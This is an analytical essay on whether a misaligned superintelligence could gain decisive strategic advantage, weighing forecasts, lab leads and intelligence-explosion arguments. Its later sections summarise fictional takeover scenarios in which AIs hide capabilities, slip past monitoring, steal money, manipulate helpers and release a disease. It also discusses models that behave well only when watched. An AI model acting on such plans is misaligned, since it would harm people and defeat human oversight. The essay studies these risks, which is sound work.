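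In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky (2026) compares the problem to repairing a spacecraft. NASA built its Viking 1 lander to receive software by radio, so that engineers could fix some faults after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update, so they couldn't correct the mistake. A superintelligence that stopped people from changing its goals would also leave them unable to correct their mistakes, but it would do so deliberately.

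In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) connects the idea to decisive strategic advantage. On his reading, the first critical try comes when an AI could take over if it chose to. Until then people are safe because the AI is too weak, and afterwards their safety depends on its motives. They may not know when that moment arrives, and a more powerful system might later put them in the same position again.

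Carlsmith points out that critical tries are common and often harmless. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one, because the water might contain a deadly poison, but it hardly ever does. People also get some difficult things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, which worked because engineers had learned enough from less dangerous missions. A critical try is frightening only if failure is reasonably likely and safer practice is a poor guide to the real thing. Yudkowsky believes both are true of superintelligence, but neither follows from the fact that people get only one chance.

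### What can weaker systems teach?

Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but he disagrees that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. He says Yudkowsky often moves from the first claim to the second. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that suddenly overpowers humanity with nanotechnology, machines built at the scale of molecules. Christiano expects that by the time such an AI exists, slightly weaker ones will already have killed people in more boring ways or transformed scientific research. He also thinks developers will train systems continuously as their abilities grow, so alignment never has to hold through one large jump in ability.

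The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a similar reply in the discussion under his *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that there would be many Bobs. One would do an intern's work, a later one would manage a team, and another might run a real town and then a province. To surprise everyone at the end, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak expects increasingly large, visible failures. If things ended badly anyway, he thinks it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

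To see how much many shots might help, suppose there are ten generations of misaligned models before the first one that could take over, and each has a 20% chance of giving itself away. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

That is encouraging, but it assumes that each model's chance of revealing its misalignment is independent of the others'. If training taught them all to behave well whenever somebody might be watching, ten well-behaved models would be hardly more reassuring than one. People would also have to fix the cause of any failure they saw, since training that only punished the visible behaviour might teach the next model to hide it.

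Yudkowsky and his allies reply that weaker systems differ from the first superintelligence in the respect that matters, because they could not have won against humanity. A misaligned system that expects to lose has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, but that reason disappears once it expects to win. Yudkowsky writes in *Irretrievability* that you can't find out whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten. Gradual progress doesn't remove the difficulty, because at some point people would still have to build a system that could win. Failures may not grow in proportion to ability either. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, also on the book's website, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

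This reply is correct but incomplete. Developers can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world to see what it does. But as one of Barak's commenters wrote, a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. Few of the differences between the two places affect the machine. A real chance to take over would greatly change the behaviour of a system that had been hiding its goals, but it might barely change the behaviour of one that had nothing to hide. Experiments on weak systems can therefore help by showing which kinds of training produce hidden goals. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could try to bring on later problems early and study them, but he doubts that they would foresee all the dangerous ones or that their solutions would still work on a superintelligence.

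The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence for Barak's view. Hundreds of agents misbehaved seriously and visibly, long before any AI could have taken over the world. But those agents were trying to pass a test within days, and a system pursuing a larger aim over a longer time might not have revealed itself so early.

By 2026 the two sides had moved closer on the principle. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky insists he never meant that people could learn nothing from weaker AIs. NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes but still lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was a slow leak of fuel vapours during eleven months in space, which no ground test had reproduced. Sam Marks, one of the critics Yudkowsky seemed to be answering, replied in the comments that every level of capability carries some risk of irrecoverable catastrophe.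 Marks expects that preparing with weaker AIs can substantially lower the overall risk.

The remaining disagreement is about how much people can learn in time, which nobody has a good way to measure. One commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement of its case, judged that three years of work on near-human systems would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely. According to a review of the book in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, three open questions leave the book's thesis unproven, and one of them is what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

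### How the premises combine

Suppose each of the five premises has a probability of 80%, given that the ones before it are true. The probability that all five hold is then

$$P(1)\,P(2\mid 1)\,P(3\mid 1,2)\,P(4\mid 1,2,3)\,P(5\mid 1,2,3,4) = 0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

These figures are illustrative, but they show how quickly doubts add up. Someone who finds every premise quite likely should still expect the argument as a whole to fail two times in three. The combined probability is also very sensitive to small differences of opinion. It is 59% if each premise is given 90%, and 8% if each is given 60%. A sceptic who gives four premises 80% but the other only 10% ends up with 4%.

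Giving every premise the same probability is unrealistic, though. A system with complete control of the world could probably prevent anyone from building a rival, so the last premise should be given much more than 80%. Raising it to 100% brings the total to 41%. The fourth premise would be nearly certain for a paperclip maximiser, but much less certain for a system that was content with its situation.

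The 33% is the probability of any singleton, and a disaster would also require the system to be misaligned. If the probability of misalignment is one half, and misaligned and aligned systems are equally likely to take control, the five premises lead to a bad singleton about 16% of the time and to a better one equally often.

Disaster could also happen without a single leader. Carlsmith describes cases in which several AIs could take over by coordinating, though none could do it alone. In other cases, AIs seek power separately, perhaps while fighting each other, and people can't recover from the combined effect. He thinks coordinated takeovers would be harder to rule out than a takeover by one system, because people may need powerful AIs to guard against other powerful AIs. If all the systems are misaligned, and there is still a 20% chance of disaster by some other route when the five-step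 argument fails, the total chance of disaster is 33% plus a fifth of the remaining 67%, or about 46%.

Christiano thinks a single failure is very unlikely to lead to one AI suddenly overpowering everybody, but he also thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. He adds that there can be several separate routes to safety as well as to disaster, so counting only the routes to disaster would overstate the risk.

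People can also go wrong by estimating each premise in isolation, because the premises share causes. Imagine an even chance that AI progress turns out to be explosive. If it does, each premise has a probability of 95%, and if it doesn't, each has a probability of 65%. Suppose too that the premises are independent once the speed is known. Taken one at a time, each still comes out at 80%, and multiplying them gives 33% as before. But the correct figure is

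$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.95^5 + 0.65^5\right) \approx 0.44$$

because the premises tend to be true together. Explosive progress would widen the leader's advantage and give everyone else less time to respond, which would make it easier to take control and to keep it. Good evidence that progress will be gradual would lower most of the premises at once, and in this example it would cut the total from 44% to 12%.

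## How far ahead would the first system be?

A lead of a given length also matters more when progress is faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for METR that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. If capability itself doubled at that rate, a project three months ahead of its rival would be about 1.8 times as capable. If capability doubled every half month, the same project would be 64 times as capable as its rival.

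| Capability doubles every | One month's lead | Three months' lead | Six months' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 3.6 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| Half a month | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |

METR's earlier estimate was seven months, and nobody has observed anything like the last two rows. Whether they ever occur depends on the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People usually call a takeoff fast if it lasts days or months and slow if it lasts years or decades. Thomas Larsen, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, considers both terms very unclear (Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*). They also leave out how the pace changes during a takeoff. A takeoff that lasted three years could still end with a few very fast months, and a leader's advantage would depend on the doubling time in those months.

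### What the doubling time measures

METR's 3.6-month doubling time describes growth in models' time horizons, not in their power or general ability. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as how long humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. On this trend, a rival three months behind would have a horizon of about 15 hours. Nobody knows whether that difference would matter in a struggle for control. The rival might have ten times as many chips, and skill at long programming tasks is poor evidence of skill at persuading generals to take its side.

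Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has units of equal size. One more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature, but five more points on a benchmark may reflect a large improvement or a trivial one. If Lewis is right, the factor of 1.8 compares task lengths and can't be read as "almost twice as capable". The table still shows how quickly the gap in task length grows for a fixed lead in time as progress speeds up, but it doesn't show how large a gap would make the first system the only one that matters.

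The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But such an error would shift the leader's and its rival's horizons together, so it would have less effect on an estimate of the gap between them.

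A bigger worry is which tasks are measured. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easier to test models and to train them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, a task that needs judgement, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

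Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons that benchmarks imply with data OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark figures for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a year and a half of progress. The comparison is rough, partly because an 80% standard is harsh if some of the jobs were impossible. A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would leave the companies' relative positions unchanged. But Naam found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continues, any lead is worth less than the table suggests.

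### When AI does the research

The doubling time could fall a great deal if AI systems took over improving AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, reports that the hardware available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of any given ability was falling about tenfold. Together these trends would let the number of AI systems doing research grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort. If AI systems and humans did equal amounts of research at the start of a year and the trends held, total research effort would be thirteen times as large a year later.

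Some of that growth comes from new chips, which take time to design and manufacture. A software intelligence explosion would not need new chips. AI systems would improve AI software, and the better software would do more research on the same chips. Progress would keep speeding up if this loop were strong enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding further improvements.

Let *r* be the number of times that software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency here means how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. Suppose AI systems do all the research. After each doubling of efficiency they work twice as fast, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one did. If *T*ₙ is the time that doubling number *n* takes, then

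$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If *r* is 2, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. If *r* is 1, each takes six months. If *r* is 0.5, the second takes a year and the third takes two. Progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. With *r* at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than two years. That cannot happen, because physics and mathematics limit how much software can get out of the chips, and *r* would probably fall long before software reached that limit.

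In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson looked at how much past research had improved AI algorithms and concluded that the feedback from automating AI research could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden then estimated how large such an explosion would be in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They thought there was about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years.

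If three years of progress took one year, a project with a three-month lead would be ahead by as much progress as nine months bring now, which is a factor of almost 6 on METR's trend. If ten years of progress took one year, the same lead would be a factor of more than 300. In both cases the rival would have to go through the same acceleration three months later, without help from the leader's discoveries.

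The main objection is that AI research needs experiments, experiments need computing power, and faster thinking doesn't produce more chips. Imagine a project that spends half its time on thinking and programming and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI made the first half a thousand times faster, the project would still go only about twice as fast. If waiting took up only a tenth of the time, the project could go at most ten times as fast. Better researchers might reduce the waiting by choosing their experiments more cleverly. But the advantages of some algorithms may appear only in very large training runs, which need a lot of computing power however good the researchers are.

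### Has the acceleration started?

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

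The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Anthropic may be pulling away from other developers, but METR also suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

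Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, used the findings to re-examine the feedback loop. More capable models had provided much more research labour than he expected, which had roughly doubled the speed of progress without running short of computing power. He thinks this rules out the strongest version of the computing objection, that faster labour makes little difference unless the supply of chips also speeds up. It doesn't rule out a later shortage, which he always considered more plausible. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did, but still thinks an intelligence explosion "could go either way". Even without one, he expects automation to make progress two to three times faster.

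If two to three times faster means that capability doubles in a half to a third of the time, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would fall to between 1.2 and 1.8 months. A system with a three-month lead would then be about 3 to 6 times as capable as its nearest rival. That is a substantial advantage, but well short of the factor of 64 that a half-month doubling time would give.

Other evidence from the laboratories is mixed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company also cautioned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not keep pace with the growth in code and experiments.

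In November, OpenAI published a follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), which examined where the agents remain weak. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). By the usual 50% success standard, this suggests a horizon of very roughly two to four hours on real research, far below the 27 hours on METR's tasks.

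These results are compatible with METR's. A laboratory can speed up a lot by giving AI programming, monitoring and routine experiments while people still choose the direction. But the calculation with *r* assumed that AI does all the research. As long as people have to supply some of the ideas, their pace limits the whole loop, just as a shortage of chips would.

### How forecasters have responded

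The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the figure to about 75%. Their forecasts had meanwhile moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) changed the forecasts little.

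Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%. All the forecasters now think that an AI better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

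Several methods support the new date. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives the second half of 2027, without assuming any further acceleration. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These methods are not very independent, because most depend on how fast one company has improved over about a year. METR was also unsure whether the true speed-up was a factor of 1.3 or 3.

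In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) likewise thinks full automation may be less than a year away and stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck. The trend in time horizons gives less support to a sudden change. Earlier in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year, so this measure has so far shown neither the predicted slowdown nor a visible speed-up.

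The November revision is good evidence that the transition could come soon, but also that the forecasters' model left out something important. They had to discard much of their forecast within three months, and may have to do so again, in either direction. Forecasts of when AI research will become automatic also don't establish how long the doubling time will be afterwards, which determines the value of a lead.

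### Could one project stay ahead?

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a single project could gain the ability to dominate the world during a slow takeoff. He started from Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world, and imagined the Germany of 1939 transported back to 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months. Technology companies often lead by that much, so he gave at least a 30% chance that one AI project would get far enough ahead.

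One objection to the German example is that an army of 1939 needed more fuel and munitions than the industry of 1910 could supply, so its tanks might have stopped long before it ruled the world. An AI project years ahead in software would also depend on chips and electricity that everybody else produced.

In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public discoveries and keep its own discoveries secret. The project with the most secrets can therefore use more ideas than any other project, and can stay ahead even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. Its advantage would grow if its extra ideas also helped it find new ones.

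Christiano replied that secrecy is expensive. A company that keeps its inventions to itself earns nothing from them, while its competitors sell theirs and spend the proceeds on more research and computing power. Investors can make up for the lost income for a few years, as Google's parent company did for DeepMind. But if AI were making the economy grow explosively, a secretive project's backers would soon be poor compared with the backers of projects that traded. And if a project's products were good enough for it to take over the world, it could do so by selling them. Kokotajlo doubted this last point, because a company that successful would attract attention, and governments would tax it, nationalise it or let others copy it.

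A developer can avoid part of the dilemma by selling the use of an invention without revealing how it works. Google has done this with its search engine for years, and the leading AI companies now sell access to their models while keeping the weights and training methods private. This weakens Christiano's argument about trade, although access also makes customers more productive, and some of them are competitors.

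In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo himself identified a different mistake in his argument about DSA (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 a year, which puts it three years behind. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 300 a year and can make up the same 90 ideas in less than four months.

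He compared the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks. Similarly, a leader that relies mostly on public discoveries will find it very hard to keep a three-year lead while the whole field speeds up.

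How much this matters depends on what a project needs to win. If it needs a certain number of ideas that nobody else has, it can still win when a rival could find them within four months, as long as it finishes in three. If it needs several years to build factories and armies, its plan fails when its lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo accepted that the number of ideas might be the better measure of a lead. He concluded that widely shared progress makes domination by one project much less likely, but still thought that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably achieve it.

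Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed less about governments. Christiano wrote that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead in technology and eventually be able to win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He was sceptical that a small project could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company might not need to be as powerful as a government if it could take control of one.

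Both sides can now point to evidence about secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it has valuable ideas that others lack, as Kokotajlo's model requires. But Kokotajlo also told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI companies assume China has probably penetrated those companies already. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps its weights as well.

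Stealing the leader's work doesn't necessarily close the gap. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Stolen model weights would be much more useful than a blueprint, because the thief could run the model at once. But the thief would need enough chips to run it on the same scale as the leader, and would have to keep stealing as the leader improved the model.

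### A billion-dollar project, twelve years later

Christiano's simplest reason for doubting that one project could dominate the world economy was the economy's size. In 2014 he estimated that a billion-dollar team would have to become 10,000 times as productive to reach about an eighth of world output. But leading AI projects are far larger now. Suppose one spends $70 billion a year. By comparison, the world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, and the world's armed forces spend roughly $3 trillion.

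| | 2014 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Project's yearly spending | $1 billion | $70 billion (assumed) |
| Gain needed to match the world's military spending | 1,800-fold | About 40-fold |
| Gain needed to match an eighth of the world economy | 10,000-fold | About 210-fold |
| Doublings needed to match the whole economy | 16 | 11 |

A project of this size needs a gain only about one-fiftieth the size of Christiano's to reach the same share of the world economy. That is a large change in Kokotajlo's favour. But the leading AI companies have grown by selling their products to millions of people and raising money from investors, as Christiano expected successful projects to do. They have done so openly, and governments have had plenty of time to notice.

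These multipliers are only a rough guide. Much of an AI company's spending goes on serving customers rather than research. Making its staff and models forty times as productive would not give it forty times as many chips, and output worth $3 trillion would not by itself give it an army. A 10,000-fold gain would now imply output worth $700 trillion, almost six times what the world produces, and nobody could buy that much at today's prices. Other companies would also become more productive if they could use similar AI. If leading projects are now this large, their size is a weaker reason to dismiss the idea than it used to be, but such a company would still have to double in size eleven times to match the world economy.

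### How large are the gaps now?

Published benchmarks give only a rough idea of how far apart the leading developers are. Nobody can convert a difference in scores directly into a lead in months or a multiple of capability, because of the problem Lewis described.

The Remote Labor Index offers a rough way to convert a gap in scores into a lead in time. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. If the top score then doubled every three months, it would reach 40% a year later. If the second-best developer's agents scored 20% at that point, the leader would be one doubling, or three months, ahead until its rival released a better model.

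The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the best closed ones. On METR's trend, a four-month gap would mean a factor of about 2.2 in the length of tasks the models can complete. A gap like this can persist because the followers publish everything they discover, while the leaders share much less. Kokotajlo's model includes this one-way flow of ideas.

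A developer can also be much further ahead in one area than it is overall. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. If a model were seven months ahead of its nearest competitor in exploiting software flaws, and this ability also doubled every 3.6 months, its advantage would be almost fourfold. For a system trying to take control, a lead in one dangerous skill might matter more than its average score.

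All these comparisons leave out models that developers have not released. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (2026), in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published pre-training figures for OpenAI's internal models on 22 November. A key indicator for one unreleased model had fallen to 0.732. Pachocki warned that AI might greatly speed up the development of its successors as early as 2027, and called on companies to agree on limits. Outsiders could not tell from that figure how far ahead of its rivals OpenAI was, because the rivals had not published comparable figures for their own unreleased models.

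METR had better access at Anthropic but still could not be sure how advanced the company's models had been a few months earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

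Faster progress would widen these hidden gaps even if companies became no more secretive. About two months passed between the restricted release of Mythos Preview and the general release of a model of the same class. At METR's current doubling time, a company that withheld its best model for two months would be hiding a lead of about 1.5 times over what the public could see. If capability doubled every half month, the hidden lead would be 16 times.

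## Could a lead in intelligence become control of the world?

A superintelligence sixteen times as capable as anything the public had seen would still start out as software on somebody else's computers. It would have no body, and people could cut its power. To take control, it would have to avoid notice while it gathered money and human help, and it would eventually need machines that could work for it without people. Three well-known stories describe how this might happen, and they rely on quite different assumptions.

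Bostrom's version, in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, is the most abstract. Researchers build an AI that gradually takes over the work of improving itself. It prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, then acts openly, perhaps killing everyone at the outset to remove opposition. Katja Grace's guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), lists six "superpowers" that would help: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world. An AI that could out-plan and out-hack everybody else put together would have a good chance of winning, so the definition assumes much of what a takeover story needs to explain. But the AI wouldn't need all six at the start, because if it were good enough at AI research,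 it could develop the others.

In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by the essayist Gwern, a company's experimental model reads an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy that makes paperclips. The description fits its own situation so well that it begins to suspect it is Clippy, and it considers what Clippy would do. It wants the highest possible reward score rather than paperclips, and if it ruled the world it could set the score itself and protect its computers permanently. About a month after its routine training run, it launches the world's nuclear missiles.

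In Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, a company named Galvanic builds an AI called Sable. AI in Context, which made a video version, collected the passages about Sable's abilities in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, its comparison of the book and the video. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to see whether it can solve some famous math problems. If each step of Sable's thinking is worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think as much.

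### Staying hidden

Clippy escapes because nobody is watching. The crucial change happens at three in the morning, while the researcher is asleep, and appears on the graphs as a small bump. The model has live internet access because its training uses real websites, and the run is too small for the reporting rules to apply. Sable's owners are more careful. They forbid it to improve itself and set a smaller AI to monitor it, but its thinking drifts into a form that the safeguards don't detect. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but chooses not to, because the proof would attract attention.

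These lapses are believable, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated. But that attack came to light within weeks, and a takeover that needed factories would have to stay secret for much longer. MIRI, in *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, expects a superintelligence to give people no cause for concern until it is confident of winning, and doing its job well might be the easiest way to avoid raising concern.

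The stories also have to explain why no other AI stops the misaligned one. In Gwern's story, the government has a far larger system that detects Clippy and tells its staff to shut everything down. It is fairly safe because people check its work, but the checking makes it slow. The managers have no authority to act on the warning, so they run the analysis again to rule out a false alarm, and Clippy destroys the machine while they wait.

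No other AI in the story matches Sable, and the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends this choice partly on grounds of realism. In his *Book Review* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander questions the invented technique behind Sable's sudden rise, which makes a single mind cleverer the more chips it uses at once. He thinks this assumption turns a world of many AIs improving over several years into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous, and that Yudkowsky and Soares should have spent more time justifying it. They reply in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they deliberately chose a slow and comprehensible scenario, and that Sable could plausibly have leapt straight to superintelligence. AI in Context dropped the technique from its version and had Sable run as many separate copies, like a present-day model. This makes the AI more familiar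 but doesn't explain why its competitors are so far behind.

### Getting money and help

Clippy steals a fortune in cryptocurrency and spends it on rented computers, using faked faces when a supplier requires a video call. It then takes over a billion devices and turns people against each other online, starting with the experts who might identify it. Sable also steals money, and it finds human helpers, including some who believe it is their boyfriend. Later it secretly spreads a disease that people need its help to treat, and they respond by giving it enormous amounts of computing power and letting AI do much of the world's work.

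Money is useful only while other people accept it. When Grace's reading group discussed an AI that made trillions on the stock market, one member thought the world would close the markets rather than let one trader become so dominant. That seems right, at least if people knew what was happening. The AI couldn't use money in a frozen account, so it would have to spend it before anybody worked out whose it was.

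An AI might do better to find allies. Another participant in Grace's reading group offered the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as examples of a decisive advantage, because a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others objected that the Spaniards had help from European diseases and many local rebels. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have help from rebels too. A takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. The rebels in Mexico and Peru had wrongly expected to keep their advantages after the conquests.

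Alexander thinks most of Sable's crimes are unnecessary. He worked on *AI 2027*, in which a misaligned AI passes its tests, goes on sale and is gradually given control of the economy because that makes economic sense. In some ways this is more worrying than Clippy's story, because every step is legal and the owners pay for the factories. But it is also much slower, which gives people more time to notice that something is wrong.

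### Getting physical means

Sable waits to kill everyone until it has enough automated factories and robots to do without people, or has invented nanotechnology. Before then, its data centres would soon stop working without people to maintain them. Computers need replacement parts, and a chip factory needs ultrapure chemicals, precision machinery and a steady supply of electricity. The people who provide these things need food and hospitals. Clippy has swarms of nanomachines within a month. This is the least convincing step in the story, because Gwern explains how Clippy gets its computers in far more detail than how anyone builds the nanomachines.

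Suppose an AI would need a billion robots to run everything its computers depend on, and it has a million. Growing a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, which would take ten years if the robots can double their numbers every year, or ten months if they can do it every month. A cleverer AI could design robots that multiply faster, but each doubling would still use twice as much metal and electricity as the one before.

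Experiments also take time. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first part of a series on how AI might lead to world domination, notes that a new weapon may need a lot of power and slow, expensive tests, and may not work properly the first time it is used. A superintelligence would learn more from each test than people do. It could also heat a material to imitate ten years of wear in a week, but it would have to know that heat and age do the same damage, which may take another experiment to find out.

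These bottlenecks constrain an impatient AI much more than a patient one. If companies want cheap labour, they'll build robots and hand them over to whichever AI runs them best. If an AI waited, people who thought they were getting a bargain would pay for its experiments and connect its factories to the grid. The bottlenecks give people time, but they offer no protection if people use that time to remove them.

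### The limits of prediction

Long plans fail for reasons that nobody could have foreseen, and more intelligence helps only up to a point. Gwern uses a rule of thumb from game-playing programs: ten times as much computing power for planning adds about 200 Elo points, the unit in which chess players measure strength. If a player is *D* points stronger than its opponent, its chance of winning (ignoring draws) is

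$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

Ten times the computing power therefore turns an even contest into a 76% chance of winning, and ten thousand times makes it 99%. But the advantage is this large because skill decides chess games. More computing power would not help anyone win a fair lottery, and wars and financial panics fall somewhere between chess and a lottery.

In some systems, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every *d* days, starts at size *e* and makes the forecast useless once it reaches size *E*, the forecast lasts for

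$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{E}{e}$$

days. With a doubling time of two days, measuring today's conditions a thousand times more accurately adds only about twenty days. An AI planning to manipulate world politics for a year could not script the whole thing in advance if politics behaved at all like this.

An AI might not need to predict events in detail to control them. Gwern's Clippy follows the rule that "all processes that are unstable we shall control". A driver can't predict each gust of wind on a long journey, but can keep correcting the steering. An AI that watched events closely and reacted faster than anyone else could do something similar, and it would only have to beat its human opponents, whose forecasts would be even worse. The limits on prediction matter most for a plan like Sable's, where an early surprise could expose the AI before it has any means of responding.

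Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer Sable's story as a prediction. In *Resources for Part II*, they accept that any particular path becomes very unlikely once it includes a few specific choices, but argue that the outcome is easier to predict because many paths lead to it. Similarly, anyone can predict that a top chess program will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. This is a fair answer to doubts about the disease or the boyfriends in the story, but a weaker answer to doubts about supply chains, because every path to a world without people has to include machines that can maintain and replace themselves.

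### How much power does intelligence bring?

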